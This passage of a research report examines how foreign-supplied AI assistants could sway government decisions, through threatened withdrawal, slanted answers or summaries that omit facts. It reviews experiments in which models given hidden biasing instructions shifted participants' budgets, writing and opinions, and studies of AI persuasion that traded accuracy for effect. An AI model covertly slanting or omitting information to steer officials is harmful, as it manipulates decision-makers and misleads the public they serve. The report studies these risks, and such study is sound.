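The June order followed a conflict between Anthropic and the American government. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk.

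Congress created that label for cases where an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system the government depends on. Hegseth applied it to an American company after a dispute over contract terms. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute. Rozenshtein calls the designation legally dubious and says the company was still fighting it in June. Hegseth welcomed the export order that month as proof that he had been right, which lent some support to the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic.

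In the court case, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change how the model behaved during military operations if the company believed the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. Anthropic answered that it could not do either to a model running inside the military's closed networks. The American government was treating a supplier's power over a model as a security risk, even though the supplier was based in San Francisco. A foreign ministry that rents the same model from Anthropic's servers has more reason to worry, because it is exposed to both the company's decisions and Washington's.

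The conflict is also a reason not to treat a supplier and its home state as one actor. Anthropic gave up government business rather than accept the Pentagon's terms. It could refuse the Pentagon as a customer, but it did not defy a legal order from the Commerce Department.

### The same warning from Moscow and Beijing

Russian and Chinese leaders describe American AI much as American officials describe Chinese AI. At a conference in Moscow in November 2023, President Putin complained that Western models were selective and biased and often ignored Russian culture. He called foreign dominance of such systems in Russia unacceptable. At the same annual event two years later, he said that language models influence how people see the world and that Russia therefore needed its own. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China's government opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion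 or interfere in other countries' internal affairs. A Chinese safety framework published the following year lists "cognitive warfare" among the dangers of AI.

Both governments censor their own media, and a foreign threat gives them a convenient justification for doing so and for subsidising local companies. Neither produced a case in which Washington had altered a model's answers to influence them, so their statements are very weak evidence of American tampering. But their reasoning about dependence is close to Macron's, and it could still be right even though it is useful to censors.

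### Which powers states have used

Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who observed that a state at the hub of a network can cut others off from it or watch what passes through it. States have done both. The June order is a clear case of a state cutting off access, and Khan's e-mail is probably another. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described how American intelligence collected foreigners' communications from American internet companies, and the government confirmed the programme existed. There is no public record of a state using such powers to read what another country's officials typed into an AI assistant, but a demand of that kind would normally stay secret.

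There is no public record of any state secretly ordering a company to change an AI assistant's answers. The closest known case dates from January 2025, when the British government secretly ordered Apple to give it a way into users' encrypted backups, under a law that forbids companies to reveal such orders. The Washington Post reported the order in February, and Apple then withdrew the feature from British users rather than weaken it. A democratic government had tried to make a foreign company change its product in secret, but its aim was to obtain data. A law that compels a company to help with surveillance may not allow a state to dictate misleading advice. In the United States, a company could also challenge an order to give such advice as a violation of free speech.

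Changed answers are harder to notice than a withdrawn service, so the lack of a confirmed case is less reassuring than it would be for withdrawal. Anthropic's undisclosed limits on some Fable 5 answers became known within two days of the model's release, but a change that affected only one ministry might go undetected for much longer.

### Influence through the threat of withdrawal

A supplier state may be able to influence a government without touching an answer, if officials are afraid of losing the service. Suppose that losing its assistant would cost a government 50 million euros in delays, retraining and replacement. Ministers believe that a decision unwelcome to the supplier state would raise the chance of this by two percentage points. The expected cost of the decision is then:

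0.02 × €50 million = €1 million

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate which decisions the threat could affect. An expected cost of a million euros would not deter a government from a digital tax that raises 500 million a year, but it could well decide a railway tender between two almost equal bids. If the government could replace the assistant for 5 million euros, the expected cost would fall to 100,000. Being able to change supplier is therefore a direct defence against this kind of pressure, although it does little against a slant that nobody has noticed.

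This can work without the supplier state saying anything, as long as officials remember what happened in June 2026, and some do. By August, the British government had ordered an urgent assessment of the risk of losing access to the newest models, according to the Financial Times report that Minval Politika summarises. Ministers who give way know whom they are trying to please and can argue about whether it is worth it, unlike readers of a slanted answer. The public may never find out, because the file will probably show only an ordinary preference for one bidder.

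There is evidence that cutting off information can make a government change its position under extreme conditions. In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, then resumed both on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Ukraine was at war and had lost weapons as well as information, so threatening to withdraw a chatbot from a transport ministry would give Washington far less leverage. No government is publicly known to have changed a policy to keep an AI assistant.

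Governments that fear losing access to a foreign supplier's AI may also switch to another source. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with GPS, the satellite navigation system that the United States can deny to others in a crisis. That possibility alone led Europe, Russia and China to build their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Few countries could build their own versions of the most advanced AI models. Many would turn instead to Chinese open-weight models, but Beijing could restrict future versions. A ministry would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but as these gradually fell behind the newest models, its government would again feel pressure to stay on good terms with either the United States or China.

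## Records of how officials use AI assistants

A slanted assistant, or the threat of losing access to one, matters only if officials rely on the assistant. Governments publish plenty of figures on how many people use their assistants, but very little about what those people ask or how they use the answers.

### Counting users

GenAI.mil, the US Department of Defense's AI platform, is open to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*, reports on the arrival of ChatGPT and Grok around the end of August. Officials gave at least five figures for its use in 2026:

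| Date | Figure | What the figure was said to count |
|---|---|---|
| April | 1.2 million | "Discrete users" |
| 12 June | 1.5 million | People using AI "every day" |
| June | 1.6 million | Staff who had ever used the platform |
| 22 September | 1.7 million | Staff who had ever used it |
| 23 September | Up to 2 million | People using it each week |

The April figure comes from DefenseScoop (2026), and the next two come from DefenseScoop (2026) and the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) reports the fourth figure, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports the last.

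The two September figures conflict, since two million people cannot use a platform in one week if only 1.7 million have ever used it. The higher figure does not appear to be one reporter's mistake, because *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) also reports it. The official may have been counting visits, or the 1.7 million figure may have been several weeks old.

The June claim of daily use is doubtful too. If 1.5 million people each typed one prompt per working day, they would produce 30 million prompts in four weeks. The CDAO counted "tens of millions" in the platform's first six months, so most of those people probably weren't using it every day. In September, a deputy undersecretary estimated that about half a million people used it daily, according to Harper.

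Even an accurate count of users would not distinguish someone who corrects a leave request on the platform from someone who asks it which supplier to trust. Fortune (2026) also observed in June that nobody had yet shown whether the work was any good. Because the platform's suppliers are American, the figures are relevant to foreign influence mainly as a sign of how fast a large ministry can adopt an assistant. The Pentagon says only about 80,000 of its people were using such tools before the platform opened.

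Figures for the rest of the American civil service are harder to compare because civilian agencies mostly publish lists of AI projects, where a chatbot for a whole department and a trial with ten people each count as one project. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 32 generative AI projects at 11 agencies in 2023 and 282 in 2024. Use has almost certainly grown a lot since then, because in August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their assistants for a dollar.

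According to AlgorithmWatch, the British government's AI assistant, Redbox, had over 6,000 users in summer 2025, who sent about 30,000 messages a week, or about five each. By October the government was replacing it with commercial products, including ChatGPT for 2,500 civil servants at the Ministry of Justice. Redbox's closure makes officials' use of assistants harder to track, because the figures are now split across several products.

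Surveys collect officials' own accounts, which depend on memory and on what people are willing to admit. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in late 2024, participants estimated that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own trial and found no evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Time saved is also a poor measure of influence, because an official who saves half an hour by not reading the original documents loses her best chance of noticing what the summary left out.

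### What officials write with assistants

Some uses bear much more directly on decisions than others. Pentagon officials have boasted of writing reports to Congress with GenAI.mil (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). The assistant may influence members of Congress who read those reports, even if they have never used it. The CDAO is also moving a collection of more than 50,000 defence policy documents into the platform, starting with Gemini. Staff may then ask a commercial model what the rules allow.

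During the war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and cargo, built a tool that picked out and summarised relevant State Department cables, including some about whether other countries would let American aircraft land or fly over their territory. Another tool gave the commander a summary of the previous day in about 15 seconds, replacing four or five hours of staff work. These details come from an interview reported in The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, and nobody has independently verified them. If the first tool missed a cable about a closed airfield, planners might not know to look for it.

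The CIA plans to use AI "co-workers" to help draft key judgements, the main conclusions at the start of an intelligence assessment. A busy reader may read nothing else. Deputy director Michael Ellis announced the plan in April 2026, and Graves quotes him as saying the AI would also "edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". "Help draft" could mean anything from shortening an analyst's conclusion to proposing one.

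### The Chinese ship

The reported case that comes closest to a chatbot changing a government's decision happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. An analyst with US Special Operations Command Pacific asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot combined secret and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to put the finding into the standard format, and sent it up the chain of command.

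Commanders believed the report and prepared to board the ship. Military aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the chatbot's role and called off the operation, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) and the other accounts rely on a CNN story with four anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that neither the command nor the Pentagon had made a statement, and that it was unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

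If CNN's account is right, a wrong answer changed what commanders believed and nearly changed what they did. Nothing suggests that a foreign state caused the error, but a falsehood planted by one could have reached them the same way. The error spread more easily because the standard format made the chatbot's conclusion look like any other intelligence report. The plan to board a Chinese ship was alarming enough for somebody to check the evidence again, but a one-page note on railway signalling might not be rechecked.

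### What ministers have disclosed

In March 2025 New Scientist published ChatGPT prompts from Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, after a freedom of information request. According to AlgorithmWatch, there were only seven. Kyle had asked which podcasts he should appear on, what "digital inclusion" meant, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI. The last question was close to his policy work. New Scientist reported that ChatGPT answered it with a list of ten obstacles, including a lack of government support.

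These prompts show that a minister asked an American company's chatbot questions about his own brief, but not whether he believed or used the answers, or what he usually asked. Even if seven prompts picked at random from a long history included no requests for a decision, such requests could still make up 35 per cent of the history, because a sample of seven would then miss them all one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05). Kyle's seven prompts were not a random sample. The government has since rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious", a legal term for requests that it considers unreasonable or too burdensome.

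Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has described much heavier use. He told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spent one or two hours a day with chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, to structure his thoughts. He said he gives the chatbot rough ideas, asks for a structure and two or three more ideas, then thinks about the answer and tries again, usually for four or five rounds. But when AlgorithmWatch requested the prompts he had written in his official capacity, the ministry replied that he had not used AI chatbots in his role as minister.

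Both statements could be true in a narrow sense. Germany's freedom of information law covers records that serve official purposes, but not drafts and notes that nobody intends to file. The ministry may have regarded his chats as private preparation. AlgorithmWatch reasonably objects that a digital minister's thinking can hardly be separated from his job. A minister who asks a chatbot for two or three more ideas uses its output to decide which options to consider, and this may influence him more than asking for a fact would.

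The research ministry gave a similar reply about its minister, Dorothee Bär. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary*, the group had been waiting since January 2026 for an answer from the Chancellery. Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said in a speech that he tried an AI tool on his government's "active pension" plan and found what it offered astonishing, "even down to specific wording". He did not name the tool, and nobody has shown that any of its wording ended up in the law.

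Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, caused a public argument in August 2025 when he told the business newspaper Dagens industri that he used AI services quite often. He named ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat, and said he used them for a second opinion, asking what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. An editorial in the newspaper Aftonbladet accused him of falling for "the oligarchs' AI psychosis". Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, pointed out that Swedes had not voted for ChatGPT. Kristersson's spokesman said that no security-sensitive information went into the chatbots and that the prime minister used them only to get a rough idea.

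The spokesman's point about security addressed the critics' worry about spying but not their worry about influence. Asking for the opposite view is a good habit, but when the prime minister asks a chatbot, the chatbot's answer determines which opposite view he sees. Kristersson gave no example of an answer changing one of his decisions, though he may not remember one even if it happened.

All these politicians were describing their own use of chatbots, and each had some reason to appear modern or careful. Their accounts are good evidence that some ministers use chatbots, but they cannot show how much difference the answers made.

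### What Diella does

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would be the minister responsible for public procurement and would make tenders free of corruption. He appeared to be handing decisions over to the system entirely.

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services, where it helps citizens find services and obtain official documents. Albania's information technology agency developed it with Microsoft, using OpenAI's models. The decree that accompanied Rama's announcement made him responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so legal responsibility stayed with a human. Rama said the move to AI procurement would happen step by step.

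Diella does not appear to have chosen the winner of any documented tender. Its verifiable work is helping the public, so its ministerial title is very weak evidence that Albania has delegated decisions to a machine. If Diella did choose winners without a human check, a foreign state could change a decision directly by slanting Diella's answer, without having to change any official's beliefs. The people who write the tender criteria and configure the program would still have considerable power over the result.

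In October 2025 Rama also announced assistants closer to those used elsewhere. He said that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 "children", one for each Socialist member of parliament. They would follow debates, brief members on what they had missed and suggest responses, and he expected them to be working by the end of 2026. If they are built on the same American models, a foreign supplier would have a part in briefing all of the governing party's members of parliament.

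### Did chatbots write the American tariff formula?

On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced new tariffs on nearly every country. Observers soon worked out how his officials had calculated the higher rates:

tariff = ½ × (imports − exports) / imports

In 2024, for example, the United States imported goods worth about 439 billion dollars from China and had a trade deficit with it of about 295 billion. The deficit was 67 per cent of imports, and half of that, rounded up, gave a tariff of 34 per cent. The published formula had two more terms, but their values, 4 and 0.25, multiply to one, so they did not affect the result. The tariff was 10 per cent for countries where the formula gave a lower figure.

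People then asked several chatbots for a simple way to eliminate trade deficits with tariffs, and the chatbots suggested much the same method. AlgorithmWatch says the administration seems to have taken the formula from a chatbot and ignored warnings that it was simplistic, but calls the example "admittedly unprovable".

The similarity is weak evidence because the formula is so simple. Anyone who wanted to base tariffs only on trade deficits, with higher rates for larger deficits, might divide the deficit by imports. The Washington Post reported that it was unclear who had proposed the method, but that it resembled one that Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, had published during Trump's first term. A chatbot could have learned the idea from such earlier texts, and officials could have read them without its help. People also questioned the chatbots after the announcement, when they already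 knew which answer they were looking for. A chatbot with web search might have found reports about the tariffs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 20 per cent chance that officials had asked a chatbot. If they had, there was an 80 per cent chance that they would end up with this formula, and if they had not, a 40 per cent chance. Seeing the formula raises the probability that they used a chatbot to:

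(0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 33%

A strange mistake that appeared in both a chatbot's answers and the official calculation would be much stronger evidence, because it is unlikely to arise twice independently. A chat log from before 2 April, together with the drafts that followed it, could settle whether officials took the calculation from a chatbot. Even then, the records would show only that American officials took poor advice from a chatbot, not that a foreign state was involved.

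### What it would take to trace a sentence

Suppose investigators want to know whether an assistant influenced the transport ministry's decision on signalling equipment. They would need the official's exact question, the documents she attached and any pages the assistant retrieved. To rerun the question under the same conditions, they would also need the system prompt and the model version. They would need the assistant's original answer and the successive drafts of the official's note to see which sentences she had pasted in and which she had written or changed. The minister's written reasons would help them judge whether any of those sentences mattered.

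No government has publicly described a system that keeps all of this together, though some of the pieces exist. The release of Kyle's prompts shows that a British department could recover at least part of a minister's chat history. In the case of the Chinese ship, officials traced a false claim to a chatbot, although the accounts do not explain how. Britain publishes descriptions of the AI tools its departments use, but not what officials ask them.

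The official guidance that AlgorithmWatch reviewed calls for less than an investigator would need. Germany's federal guidelines require "traceable results" but let each authority decide which steps can use AI without harming traceability. Switzerland's AI competence network says officials must always be able to justify decisions based on generative AI. An official could meet that requirement by giving good reasons afterwards, without keeping the AI answer that first suggested them. Britain's guidance says officials should check AI output, but a director who receives a finished note may not know which parts came from AI.

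Graves recommends that the CIA and similar agencies track which reports an AI system has influenced, so that analysts know what to reassess if the system proves unreliable. This would be much easier than reconstructing the influence years later, as investigators had to attempt with Ana Montes's reports. Pasted text is easier to track than paraphrase, because if an official reads an answer and then writes the same argument in her own words, the drafts will show only her typing. But even pasted text doesn't prove that the AI influenced her conclusion, since she might have reached it anyway.

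Keeping such records also creates risks. A ministry's complete prompt history would be a valuable target for a foreign intelligence service. Officials who expect journalists to request their prompts may move their more revealing questions to private accounts, where the ministry keeps no record.

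## Experiments on whether a slanted assistant changes decisions

Records cannot show whether an official would have reached the same conclusion without her assistant, but experiments can answer that question for groups of people. Researchers randomly give some participants a slanted assistant and others a neutral one or none, then compare what the groups think or decide.

### Dividing a city's budget

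*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiment that comes closest to government work. The researchers recruited 299 Americans online, about half Democrats and half Republicans, and had each one talk to GPT-3.5. Some participants got a version with hidden instructions, similar to a system prompt, that made it liberal. Others got a conservative version or a neutral one. Participants knew they were using AI, but nobody told them it might be slanted.

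In one task, each participant played a mayor with leftover money to divide among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. Participants sent the model a first division, read its comments, exchanged at least three messages with it and settled on a final division. Democrats who talked to the conservative model took an average of 5.7 percentage points from education and 2.7 from welfare, and gave 5.5 more to veterans and 3.0 more to public safety. Republicans who talked to the liberal model took an average of 6.6 points from public safety and gave 5.0 more to education. Only the shifts of five points or more were statistically significant compared with the neutral group's.

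In the other task, participants gave their opinion on an obscure political subject, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They then asked the model about it and gave their opinion again. In five of eight comparisons, the slanted model moved people significantly further in its direction than the neutral model did. The results did not change when Fisher and colleagues looked only at people who had known nothing about the subject. On two subjects that liberals usually support, the supposedly neutral model also moved participants from both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no further effect.

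Of the people who had used a slanted model, 54 per cent recognised afterwards that it was biased, but they had shifted about as much as those who hadn't noticed. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from noticing. Still, it does not support the idea that officials can discount a slant once they have spotted it.

The three versions of the assistant stressed different aspects of the budget. The conservative one talked more about security, for example, and the liberal one more about fairness. The slanted versions did not argue more aggressively than the neutral one. Fisher and colleagues had another AI model label the conversations, and it found much the same persuasion techniques in all three groups. A reviewer looking for errors might miss this difference in emphasis.

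The experiment differed greatly from a mayor's job, because participants played the role for only a few minutes and would never have to defend their budget to a council. Fisher and colleagues also measured opinions only once, right after the chat. The task encouraged people to take advice, and almost half of them asked the model how it would divide the money. On the other hand, officials ask assistants for advice too, and the experiment used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than the ones officials use now.

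### Writing with a slanted assistant

Many officials use an assistant to draft text without asking for its opinion. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether this can change what the writer thinks. The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote without suggestions. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

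People using the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. This effect on opinion is small by the usual standards of psychology. The effect on the text was more than twice as large, which matters in a ministry because a director sees only the note an official writes.

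Haste explains part of the assistant's effect on what people wrote. Posts written in under 160 seconds leaned most towards the assistant's side, but those that took four to six minutes leaned that way too. Participants did most of the writing themselves, composing 63 per cent of their sentences without accepting any suggestion and accepting only 11.5 per cent of sentences whole.

Some of the same researchers have since improved on this design. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. Those who saw suggestions favouring the tests ended up almost half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. This is equivalent to nearly half of them moving one step,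 such as from "not sure" to mild support. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions.

A third group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and their opinions changed less. An assistant that helps an official draft a note may therefore influence her more than one that only gives her the same points to read, at least on matters of opinion.

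Williams-Ceci's team had not asked participants for their views before the first experiment, which was a weakness. In the second, which had 1,097 participants, the team recorded their views weeks before the writing task. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with criminal convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The views of those who saw suggestions moved towards the slant of the suggestions, while the views of those who wrote alone did not change.

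### Noticing the slant, and warnings about it

In the experiment on social media, 10 per cent of the people who agreed with the assistant's view said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30 per cent of those who disagreed. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the people who received suggestions from Williams-Ceci's assistants called them "reasonable and balanced". Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. An official's sincere denial that an assistant influenced her is therefore weak evidence that it didn't.

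Williams-Ceci's team told some participants before the writing task that the assistant was biased, and told others straight afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift. The team had expected the warnings to work because similar ones have had some success against misinformation.

The general warnings may have failed because they told the writer to be careful without giving her any arguments besides the slanted ones. A more specific warning, such as "this assistant favours the manufacturer and has left out two security reports", might work better, but a ministry could give it only if it had already found the slant. The usual chatbot disclaimer, that the system can make mistakes, is vaguer than the warnings that failed.

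Nobody has yet established why writing with a slanted assistant changes opinions. People may adjust their views to fit what they have written, or the suggested arguments may simply come to mind more easily afterwards. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation that fits office work quite well. It found that people who write with AI stop searching their own memory for ideas and instead evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen. For this reason, Naaman writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

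### Arguing with an AI

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues told 19 AI models to change people's minds and measured how well they succeeded, testing them on almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Both methods worked largely by getting the models to supply more information, and both tended to make them less accurate.

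In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who argue for a living could persuade as well as AI. AI models and several kinds of people argued for the same ten positions on British policy. Each participant rated a position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The human persuaders had strong incentives, including a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters among them helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

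| Persuader | Average shift towards the persuader's side, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The AI models had an advantage because they could write longer replies faster. They averaged 294 words per reply and answered almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, they did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. People could not tell the true claims from the false ones, and both were about equally persuasive.

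The researchers also tested a small but real decision by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

Most of the effect wore off. In September 2026 the researchers followed up with people who had discussed the policy issues five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. One conversation would therefore do little for a foreign state that wants to change a ministry's general outlook, but the fading would not matter if the aim were to influence a note the official had to finish that day.

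An assistant would probably influence a minister less than these results suggest, because the minister reads a one-page brief and never talks to the assistant. But the official who drafts the brief could talk to it at length. If it persuades her, the minister will hear its argument from a colleague he trusts.

### Leaving something out of a summary

An official who reads that a manufacturer's equipment is the safest on the market can ask for proof or call a competitor. If a summary leaves out a security flaw, she has no claim to dispute. Her opinions may not change either, because she has no view on the flaw before or after reading the summary.

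This makes the persuasion experiments a poor guide to the effects of omission. They measured shifts on an opinion scale, which could show no change in an official even if an omission had reversed their decision. The explanation for the AI's success also doesn't apply to omission, because the models persuaded people by adding claims rather than leaving them out. The budget experiment is more relevant because its models worked partly by stressing some considerations over others. But participants could see all four spending areas on the screen throughout, so the model could not make them forget an area such as schools.

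The effect of an omission depends heavily on what the reader already knows. A railway engineer who remembers the flaw from a conference will notice that the summary leaves it out, and the omission will then harm the assistant's reputation more than the decision. A generalist who recently moved from the fisheries department will miss the omission. None of the experiments described here tested this, although a researcher could do so fairly easily by giving officials the same file and randomly removing one important fact from half of the summaries.

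### Cadets, civil servants and the public

Research on automation bias deals with advice that is simply wrong. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy's. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the tendency levelled off among those with the most. If the same holds in ministries, a short introductory course on AI could make some officials less careful.

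In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the task with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each aircraft from its wings and tail. They then received advice described as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

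When the AI's advice was wrong, members of the public switched to its answer in about 18 per cent of cases and the cadets in about 8 per cent, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Kahn and colleagues also report lower figures, 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, but these appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds where the advice was right.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45 per cent of the time, and conclude that people ignore good advice more often than they accept bad advice. This conclusion is doubtful. They say they looked at cases where the AI contradicted the participant, but their figures for the public cover 1,592 rounds, almost exactly the number of easier rounds in which the public got any AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 0.45 ≈ 1,580). The figures therefore seem to count people who had already given the right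 answer, and had nothing to change, as having rejected the advice.

The difference between the cadets and the public is more convincing, but its cause is unclear. The cadets knew more about AI and did much better in practice rounds of the task, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. They did the experiment in 2025, while the public did it in 2022, mostly or entirely before ChatGPT was released. Military training may have helped, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but the comparison cannot establish that.

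The cadets followed advice nearly twice as often when the researchers described its source as thoroughly tested. This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that official approval can increase the influence of a slanted assistant. Calling an assistant "sovereign" may have the same effect.

Other tasks have produced higher rates. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw the answer of an AI that researchers had biased. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed. This rate counts only disagreements, which partly explains why it is higher than the cadets' rate. Judging the faces was also a matter of impression, while the aircraft had a correct answer that people could check against a guide. A lot of official work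 is more like judging the faces, in that it relies on impressions more than on answers that can be checked.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. The experiments tested whether people were more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. Neither the civil servants nor members of the public were. In one experiment, members of the public followed advice more readily when it matched a stereotype about a social group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants did not. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were careful because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits with the help of a discriminatory algorithm.

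These findings conflict less than they seem to. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested whether people trust a machine more than a human expert and found that they did not. That is only mildly reassuring about foreign influence, because officials take human experts seriously, and a slanted assistant could sway them with no more authority than a consultant has. The American experiments counted how often people accepted wrong advice. Most of the time they rejected it, but accepting it even occasionally can lead to a bad decision.

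Selective reliance is harder to reconcile with the experiments on slanted assistants. In the writing experiment on social media, people who agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions and were less likely to notice its slant. Yet Democrats moved towards the conservative model and Republicans towards the liberal one, probably because people who already agreed with a model could not move much further towards its views. For them, the assistant would instead preserve a view that new evidence should have weakened, and an experiment that counts changes of opinion would miss this effect.

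### Expertise, colleagues and accountability

Knowing the subject probably helps somewhat. In the experiment with debaters, the AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less. In the budget study, self-rated knowledge of AI helped only in some cases. Neither result shows how a specialist with 20 years in railway safety would respond to a bad summary of her own field.

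A second reader is the most common protection in a ministry, but the evidence that it works is poor. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) compared people working alone with teams of two in a simulated flight task. The teams were just as likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer and to miss a problem it had failed to report. Training people about automation bias made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but it did not reduce the number of unreported problems they missed. The study is old and its computer did not write prose, but it is one of the few that directly tested whether people miss what a computer leaves out.

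Groups can also share biases that have nothing to do with computers. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on foreign policy choices. Groups were as prone as individuals to the biases tested, whether or not someone was in charge, and more diverse groups did no better.

Accountability has somewhat better support. In another simulated flight task, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants that they would have to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Those participants made fewer errors of both kinds. Officials are accountable for their work, so the effects may be smaller in a ministry than in an online survey. But the benefit presumably depends on what people have to answer for. An official who expects to be asked about a late note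 but not about a missing source has little reason to check the summary.

A committee in which everyone has used the same assistant has a further problem. Suppose ten officials each score a manufacturer's security out of 100, and their honest judgements vary with a standard deviation of 12 points. If their errors are independent, the standard deviation of the average is:

12 / √10 ≈ 3.8 points

If a slanted assistant raises every official's score by 5 points, the average will be 5 points too high however many officials take part. Adding members makes the committee's score more stable but doesn't reduce this error, and the members' close agreement may reassure the minister. If only half of the officials used the assistant, the error would fall to 2.5 points, and a gap between the two groups might lead somebody to ask why.

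### From an experiment to a tender

Judging from the experiments, a slanted assistant will probably affect the text that officials write with it and some of their views at the time, even when they believe they are in control. The effect appeared in people from different parties, on different subjects and with several models. Civil servants are probably not immune, and it would be unwise to rely on a warning label to protect them.

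The sizes of the effects are much less likely to carry over to officials. Most participants knew little about the subject, had only minutes to spend on it and lost nothing by being wrong. Jakesch and colleagues deliberately gave their assistant a strong slant to see what was possible, while an attacker who wanted to stay hidden would choose a weaker one. However, officials may use the same assistant every day for years, which could make the effects larger. The experiments measured the effects of only one or two sessions, so they cannot show whether small shifts add up or people learn to resist.

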